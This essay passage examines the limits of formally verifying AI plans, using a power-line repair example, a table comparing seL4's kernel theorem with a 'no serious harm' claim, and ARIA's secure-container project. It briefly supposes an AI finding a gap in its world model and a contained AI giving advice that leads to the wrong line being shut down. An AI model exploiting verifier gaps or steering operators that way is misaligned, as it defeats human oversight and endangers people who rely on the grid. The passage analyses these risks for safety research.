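Suppose an AI system proposes to shut down one of a town's two power lines tomorrow for repairs. The other line can carry 95 megawatts, and the world model allows for any demand between 60 and 90 megawatts. A verifier can prove in one step that the other line will meet demand, because 90 is less than 95.

A cautious engineer might widen the range to between 0 and 120 megawatts in case the weather turns cold. The wider range is more likely to include the actual demand, but the proof fails, so the gatekeeper rejects the repair even if demand would only have reached 80 megawatts. A verifier that rejects every plan is safe but useless. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anybody can find ranges that are both wide enough to be true and narrow enough to prove anything useful. Engineers can probably find such ranges for a power line with years of measurements.

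Even a successful proof shows only that the line will not be overloaded. The next table compares seL4's main theorem with the broader claim that the repair plan causes no serious harm:

| | seL4's main theorem | "This plan causes no serious harm" |
|---|---|---|
| What somebody proves | The C code does only what the specification allows | In every situation the model allows, the chance of serious harm stays below a limit |
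| What the specification covers | The kernel's own operations | Every kind of serious harm, to anyone, for as long as the effects last |
| Assumptions about computers | The compiler, assembly code, startup code and hardware work as described, and devices do not overwrite protected memory | The same kinds of assumption, for every computer that checks the plan or carries it out |
| Assumptions about equipment | None beyond the computer | The line can carry 95 megawatts in tomorrow's weather, and the meters are accurate |
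| Assumptions about people | None | Customers use no more than 90 megawatts, and the repair crew works on the right line |
| Assumptions about opponents | Nobody tampers with the hardware | Nobody drives up demand on purpose, and the AI has not found a gap in the model |
| How people can check the assumptions | Review the remaining code and test many identical boards | Study past demand and earlier repairs, which may not resemble tomorrow's |

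The kernel theorem needs no assumptions about people because it covers only what the kernel does. Programs running on the kernel can affect it only through a small set of calls, and the proof covers every call, so the theorem holds whatever those programs try to do. There is no such limit on what can affect the repair plan. For example, a hospital may have a faulty generator, or a driver may hit a pole on the remaining line. The table could always need another row, and nobody can show that it is complete.

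One of ARIA's projects aims to keep an AI system inside a secure container. This is therefore much closer to what seL4's developers achieved than proving that the system's plans are harmless would be. Dalrymple called the container the easy part. But a theorem about a container covers only what the AI can do from inside it. The theorem would still be true if the AI recommended shutting down the wrong line and an engineer followed the advice.
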